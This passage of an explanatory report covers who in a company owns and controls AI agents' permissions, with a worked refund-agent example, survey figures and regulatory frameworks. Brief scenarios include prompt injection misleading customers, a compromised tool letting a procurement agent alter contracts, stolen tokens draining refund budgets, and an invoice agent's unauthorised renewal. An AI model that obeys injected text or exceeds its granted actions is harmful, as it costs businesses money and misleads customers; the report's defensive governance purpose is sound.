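In one of the CMA's examples, an agent handling refunds has to respect customers' statutory rights, such as those for faulty goods, and any longer return period in the shop's own terms. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its conversations and correct mistakes quickly. These rights and terms limit how a shop can protect itself against false claims. If the payment system's daily budget runs out, the shop can pass the next refund to an employee, but it can't let the agent tell a customer with a faulty lamp that she isn't entitled to a refund.

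The guidance doesn't cover outside attackers. If an injection made the agent mislead customers about their rights, the comparison with employees suggests that the shop would still be responsible, though the CMA doesn't say how it would treat a shop that had taken sensible precautions. If a criminal obtains a false refund, the shop has lost its own money and hasn't necessarily treated any consumer unfairly. The guidance also doesn't cover whether a shop that compensates its customers can recover the cost from the supplier.

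The CMA recommends correcting an agent's mistakes by refining its prompts and workflows. That may well fix an agent that repeatedly fails to apply the extended returns period, but it won't reliably stop someone who is trying to deceive the agent. A shop could therefore follow the CMA's examples closely and still have no enforced limit on refunds.

### When outsiders steal data

The Instagram takeovers are a more useful precedent for theft of customers' data than any of these texts. Meta filed breach notices with US state authorities, although outsiders had carried out the attack and Meta said its assistant had worked as intended. The notices covered the effect on users, whatever part of the system was at fault. But Meta both built and ran the assistant, so the case can't show who has to notify customers when the supplier and the deployer are different companies.

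### Legal liability and the duty to prevent the loss

A company can't work out which controls it needs just from knowing who could sue it. It can lose a lot of money without being liable to anyone, as when the lamp shop pays out $42,000 in false refunds. It can also be liable for a harm that costs it almost nothing directly, such as a leaked list of home addresses.

It also doesn't show which employees should build them. California law refers to a defendant, which for a business agent will usually be the company. The CMA comes closest to naming a person when it refers to a reviewer with "appropriate experience", but the business chooses who that is. It could be the owner of a five-person shop, or someone in customer support, legal or security at a larger company. OpenAI advises having an accountable owner for each agent, but this is not a legal duty.

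In Moffatt's case, the chatbot and the web page gave opposite answers about the same fare. Different departments may have maintained them, each unaware of what the other had published. The tribunal did not need to find out, because Air Canada was responsible for both.

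## How companies assign and maintain ownership of agent permissions

Someone at the company has to decide what each agent may do, because an agent keeps its permissions until someone changes them. The best figures on who makes these decisions come from the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, sponsored by Aembit.

### Who owns agents' access now

The survey asked who was mainly responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and get access to systems. Baron reports that security was the primary owner in 28% of organisations, development or engineering in 21%, IT in 19% and a specialised identity team in 9%. Another 9% had no clear owner. (The remaining 14% presumably named somebody else or didn't know.)

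Most respondents (77%) named a team that owns agents' access, despite Help Net Security's headline that "At most companies, nobody knows" who owns it. Baron's heading, that no single team owns agents' access, is true of the sample as a whole, since no department leads in a majority of companies. It doesn't show that several teams share the job inside a typical company, because each company could have a single owner, such as security at one and engineering at another.

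Ownership is absent when nobody has the job, and divided when several teams each have part of it. The survey found absent ownership in about 9% of responses. It measured divided ownership less directly, because respondents named one primary owner even if other teams were involved. The closest figure comes from a question about who is responsible after an agent does something unwanted, where 9% said that several teams share responsibility and 15% weren't sure. A company without an owner has to appoint one, while a company whose teams share ownership has to decide which of them can refuse a permission.

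In answer to the same question, 18% named business or product owners. At most 14%, the entire unexplained share, could have named a business team as the owner of access. So at a few of these companies, a product manager apparently has to answer for permissions that another department set.

The survey question was also about teams, so some of the 77% may have a responsible department but no particular employee who looks after the permissions. The share with a named permission owner is probably lower.

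### Three ways to divide the work

A support team knows which refunds are normal and has to face the customers if its agent goes wrong, a combination of knowledge and motive that no other department has. If the team also owns the agent's permissions, it can remove an unused tool the same afternoon.

But the support team also wants to launch the agent, and every extra permission makes that easier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because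 they show a trusted agent at work. A team under pressure to get procurement running could easily have granted the same broad access, let other agents rely on the output, and left the permissions unchecked after launch.

A central security team has no launch date to meet and can see all the company's agents. It may notice that two agents share a key, or that one writes the notes another reads. It can also apply the same rules to every agent. Only 22% of Baron's respondents said their organisation applied its access rules to agents very consistently.

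The security team doesn't know the business, so a security analyst would see nothing unusual in a second replacement lamp for the same order. Central approval also creates a queue. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives, and a support manager who has waited three weeks for approval may well build the agent with her own login.

The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency to try to keep its review queue short. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's software architects. This saves time, but it doesn't give reviewers a better understanding of the business.

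A company can also let the product team decide what the agent is for, while the owner of each connected system limits what it can do in that system. For example, the head of support decides that the agent should refund broken lamps, and the payments manager decides which refunds the payment system will accept from it. Each makes the decision she knows most about, and neither can widen the agent's powers alone. The limits will also apply to later agents, which other teams may build without telling anyone.

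This arrangement misses problems that span more than one system. The owners of the vendor list and the payment limit would each have accepted the unauthorised renewal by OpenAI's invoice agent. A system's owner may also not know that an agent now does the work she wrote the rules for. She may have set no daily refund budget, for example, because an employee could process only 40 refunds a day, a limit that doesn't apply to the agent.

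For agents that move money or edit records, divided ownership seems the best of these arrangements, provided that one person in the product team, the permission owner, is responsible for everything the agent can do across all systems. If the company has a security team, it can supply standard limits, test the agent by attacking it, and help when something goes wrong.

IMDA's example allocation of responsibilities is fairly close to this. Senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Security teams provide baseline safeguards and regular attack tests, and users report problems. But the example gives no separate role to the person who runs the payment system, the one who can enforce a refund limit.

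### The refund agent's decisions, by role

Suppose the lamp shop has grown large enough to have finance and IT staff. It could divide the decisions about its refund agent like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the shop settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of support | Refunds for broken or missing goods only |
| Loss limit | Finance director | No more than $1,000 a day |
| Payment-system rule | Payments manager | Original card, no more than the customer paid, approval above $50, daily budget of $1,000 |
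| Credential | IT administrator | A separate account that can only issue refunds |
| Monitoring | Finance analyst | Daily comparison of refunds with returns |
| Emergency stop | Support shift manager | May stop the agent on suspicion, without asking |

The head of support owns the agent's permissions. She doesn't set the loss limit, because a higher limit would make her team's work easier while finance bears the loss. The shift manager controls the emergency stop because he is there on a Saturday night. Stopping the agent by mistake makes some customers wait longer for their refunds, but if he has to find a director first, the shop may lose the rest of the day's budget.

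The chart has a name in every row but still leaves a gap, even when everyone on it does their job. Suppose marketing gives the agent a tool that issues up to $50 in store credit. The credit comes from the loyalty system, which marketing runs, so the payment system doesn't count it towards the budget. At the 30 successful attempts a day assumed earlier, attackers could take $1,500 in credit on top of $1,000 in refunds, while the finance director believes the limit is $1,000.

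The shop needs another row for the combined effect of all the agent's tools. The head of support owns that row and should tell the finance director whenever a new tool lets the agent give away something of value.

A published chart from PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, has a similar gap. IMDA describes how the firm divides responsibility for an agentic system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on matters such as access rights, and a development group builds and monitors the system. Specialists review the drafts. The chart doesn't show who has the final say on access rights or who withdraws them. PwC's broader governance rules may settle this, and the gap matters little while people check every draft. But if a shop copied the chart for a refund agent, it would have a team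 advising on permissions and no one clearly responsible for deciding them.

### The life of one permission

The shop's agent has permission to refund up to $50 to the original card without approval. The request for that permission should describe the job rather than the tool. If the head of support asks IT to "connect the payments tool", the agent may also get permission to charge cards and download transactions.

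Before a company gives an agent more access, OpenAI advises it to write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. For this permission, it is enough to write a few lines saying that customers may lie about breakages, that their emails and photos can influence the agent, and that an employee has to approve anything above $50.

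The shop then enters the permission in a register. OpenAI's version lists every agent, including pilots, with its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would go further by denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the register and periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running.

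The comparison is worth making because a register contains only what people remembered to enter. The IT administrator could use the payment system to list every account that issued a refund last month. An account on that list but missing from the register might belong to a forgotten script, an undeclared agent, or a thief.

Before the permission takes effect, the payments manager runs an abuse test with the agent's own credential. She tries to refund $51 without approval, send a refund to a different card, and refund the same order twice. The payment system has to refuse all three. She is a better tester than the person who built the agent, who will tend to try the things it was built to do. She should record what she tried as well as the result, so that the next owner knows what the test covered.

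The grant should also have an end date, after which the agent loses the permission unless a person renews it. A short-lived credential is different because it may expire every hour but renew automatically for years.

IMDA gives an example from Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation for that month. It states which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and the most the agent may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware blocks any action outside these terms. (Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study gives no figures on how well the arrangement has worked.)

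This method suits payroll because each run has a natural end. Refunds are continuous, so the shop might grant the permission for 90 days at a time. If nobody renews it, the shop could lose its refund agent on the busiest weekend of the year, but a reminder two weeks before the permission expires should prevent that. Stopping an owner from renewing without looking is harder, though the renewal form could at least show her how often the agent used the permission and how much it paid out.

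Some changes should trigger a review before the end date. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments as triggers. If the agent starts reading order notes at the warehouse's request, its refund permission stays the same, but more people can write text that influences how the agent uses that permission. IMDA also advises companies to define such triggers, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. In the procurement example, the risk grew when other agents began to rely on the procurement agent, and its team might not have noticed. A regular review can catch such changes if the owner asks which people and systems now use the agent's output.

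Before the head of support leaves, someone else has to take over the agent permissions she owns. The simplest way is to add the handover to the checklist that already covers her laptop and door pass. Her successor should read the register entry and either accept each permission or let it lapse. The handover is harder if she connected a tool with her own login, because closing her account will break the agent and leaving it open keeps a former employee's access in use.

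To withdraw an agent's permission to issue refunds, the IT administrator has to remove the refund tool from the agent, remove the permission in the payment system, and cancel the account's key. Removing only the tool would still let anyone with the key issue refunds through the account. The administrator should keep the register entry and add the end date, because someone investigating an odd refund later will need to know whether the agent could have made it.

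### Microsoft's sponsors

Microsoft has built part of this life cycle into Entra, its system for managing who can sign in to what. According to Microsoft's documentation, every agent identity in Entra must have a sponsor, a businessperson who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to renew or remove it. The sponsor can request access for the agent, with a business reason, and may be asked during an incident whether the agent's behaviour is normal. An agent can also have an owner, which Microsoft defines as a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials.

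In the lamp shop, the head of support would be the agent's sponsor and the IT administrator its owner. The sponsor could disable the agent, or delete it in a way the owner could reverse, but couldn't change its credentials. This split is sensible because the head of support knows what the agent is for and the administrator knows how its credentials work.

If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor. This meets the requirement to have a sponsor, but the employee may not know what a sponsor does. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* rates assigning sponsors as medium effort, because a company has to find the right person for each agent, possibly across many teams, and do it again for each new agent.

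Because the technical owner is optional, an agent can have a sponsor who is accountable for it but no named person who manages its credentials. Central administrators could still step in. The shop should fill both roles for an agent that can issue refunds.

Microsoft says companies should keep sponsorship up to date when a sponsor moves or leaves, and it allows certain groups to act as sponsors. A group can continue as sponsor after one member resigns, but each member may assume that someone else is reading the access reviews. Naming one person as sponsor, with a group as backup, would make that person responsible for the reviews and still leave the agent with a sponsor if they resigned.

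Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the sponsor relationship must let people find out quickly and reliably who is responsible for an agent. This is useful during an incident, but a name in the sponsor field doesn't show that this person has ever looked at what the agent can do.

### Why stopping an agent leaves its credentials working

Suppose the shift manager notices strange refunds at 9 p.m. on Saturday and stops the agent. This shuts down the agent's software, but the payment system will still accept the agent's access token from anyone who presents it until the token expires at 10 p.m. An attacker with a copy of the token could, without using the agent, use up an untouched $1,000 budget with 20 refunds of $50.

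OpenAI points out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't stop work already under way. For example, a refund that the payment system has accepted and is holding for 24 hours will still go out unless someone cancels it. The agent may also have a separate email credential, which it can still use to send messages.

So the shop has to do both, then cancel the pending refunds and check that nothing else is still running. Depending on the payment system, a token may also still work after the IT administrator cancels the key that produced it, so he should try the old token to make sure it no longer works.

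Baron's respondents could name more than one way their organisations limit an agent's access. The most common were disabling the agent's identity and revoking its active session tokens, at 49% each, while 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% removed or changed access policies in real time, and 7% had no clear method. If a company only shuts down the environment, any copied credential still works.

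Among respondents, 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35% were moderately confident. Few companies can know this without running a drill. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy, and including a case where an attacker has compromised one of the agent's tools.

In the lamp shop's chart, the shift manager can stop the agent, but only the IT administrator can cancel its credential, so nobody can cancel it after he leaves at six. The payments manager could fix this by giving the shift manager a switch that blocks the agent's account in the payment system. That would stop new refunds from both the agent and the thief, and the administrator could cancel the credential when he returns. An Entra sponsor may face the same limitation, because disabling the agent's identity in Entra wouldn't cancel a key that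 the payment provider issued separately.

### What the frameworks ask for

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. It is voluntary, though companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The agencies' joint guidance and OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs are advice too. They ask for similar things, but differ on who or what can count as an owner:

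| | Who answers for the agent | Register | Limits on duration | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A supervising agent, a human user or a department | Central catalogue of agents and permissions | Authority limited to a time or session | On triggers the company defines |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Whoever company policy names as owner of the risk | Compared with live agents; unlisted agents get no access | Credentials issued only when needed for high-impact actions | Continuously, with access cut back after failures |
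| OpenAI | An accountable owner for each deployment | Inventory of pilots and live agents | Only as long as the work needs | When tools, data, autonomy or environment change |

OpenAI's rule comes closest to requiring an owner for permissions. IMDA says elsewhere that people and organisations remain accountable, but its rule on identity would allow a company to tie an agent to "customer support", or even to another agent. Someone handling an incident would then still have to find out whom to call. OpenAI also wants an owner for each tool or connector, which helps when several agents use the same one. Neither OpenAI's checklist nor the joint guidance covers what happens when an owner leaves, so a company that follows either should add its own rule for that.

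NIST, the US standards agency, is still working on agents. OpenAI cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and NIST's analysis of responses it received about agent security as part of wider efforts to adapt existing security frameworks. The analysis doesn't require companies to name an owner. The joint guidance also refers companies to NIST's older work on "zero trust", the principle that a system should check each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. That principle covers how the payment system should treat the agent, but the company still has to decide which employee is responsible for the agent.

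The sharpest disagreement is over which permissions to grant at all. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this rules out many agents in use today, including a support agent that can see customers' home addresses. IMDA instead asks the company to limit the risk and then decide whether it can tolerate what remains. The lamp shop's $50 refunds to the original card would probably pass IMDA's test, but the six agencies might object to the customer data the agent reads while processing them.

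### Whether ownership reduces incidents

There is no good evidence yet that registers, sponsors or expiring permissions reduce the number of incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about practices and confidence but didn't measure incidents. The companies in Singapore's framework contributed their own case studies, which mostly describe how their controls work. The automation company Dayos, for example, reports that replacing its IT ticketing software with an agent took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences, but doesn't say how many mistakes the agent made. The six agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate agents' security.

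The case for ownership therefore rests on reasoning and on past failures. Someone responsible for Salesforce's list of trusted domains, with a date for checking it, would probably have noticed that one had expired. But naming an owner isn't always enough. PocketOS's founder had himself created the key involved in its failure, so the key had an obvious owner, but he didn't know it could delete a database. Recording him as its owner would not have helped unless someone had also tested what the key could do.

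A large company could test registers and end dates by introducing them first in randomly chosen departments. It could then compare how many unused permissions each department still has, how long each takes to cut off an agent in a drill, and how much a hired attacker can achieve. These measures would be better than incident counts, which would be slow to collect and could mislead, because a department that has just started to monitor its agents will discover more incidents.

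### A minimum version for a firm without security staff

A firm of eight people can't fill the lamp shop's chart with six different names. The owner may set the purpose, the loss limit and the payment rule herself, in which case nobody checks her decisions. If her payment provider allows it, she can partly make up for this by requiring a second person's login to raise the agent's limits. Otherwise, she could ask her accountant to review the limits when he does the monthly books.

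The rest fits in a spreadsheet and a few hours of work:

- Each agent has one row, with its owner, a deputy, its purpose, what it can read and change, the most it can lose the firm in a day, and the date of the next review.
- Each agent has its own account on every system it uses, with the limits set there.
- Somebody tries to break those limits before launch and after every change to the agent's tools or data.
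- The row says how to stop the agent and where to cancel its credentials, and the owner and deputy have both done it once.
- Permissions end on the review date unless the owner renews them.

After the initial setup, reviewing three agents every quarter takes six hours a year, at half an hour per agent. The deputy matters more in a small firm than in a large one, because one person's holiday can leave a small firm with nobody who knows how to cancel a key.

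The firm will probably have to hire outside help for some tasks. If nobody there understands the customer database's permission settings, an outside IT provider should set up the agent's account and demonstrate what the agent can't do. Before launch, independent testers should try to attack any agent that reads strangers' messages and can also reach many customers' records. The firm also needs someone to call who can recover logs and find out which records an intruder saw. Many small firms already pay for outside security help, but they should check that the contract covers agents and specifies who responds outside business hours.

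A firm that can't afford this help can withhold the permissions that make it necessary. Even Dayos, whose business is building agents, limits its own IT agent. The agent can resolve about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, on its own, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. Dayos doesn't let it handle the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. IMDA likewise suggests limiting an agent's use, for example by restricting its access to sensitive data, when a supplier's product lacks adequate security features.

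For a small firm, the permissions to withhold from an agent would include changing bank details, deleting records or backups, granting access to others, sending email to any address, and downloading the customer list. An employee can do these things instead, and most of them don't come up every day in a firm of eight. Unrestricted email will be the hardest to give up, but the agent can still save drafts for someone to send. If nobody can watch the refund agent at night, the firm can set the agent's overnight refund budget to zero and let customers wait until morning.
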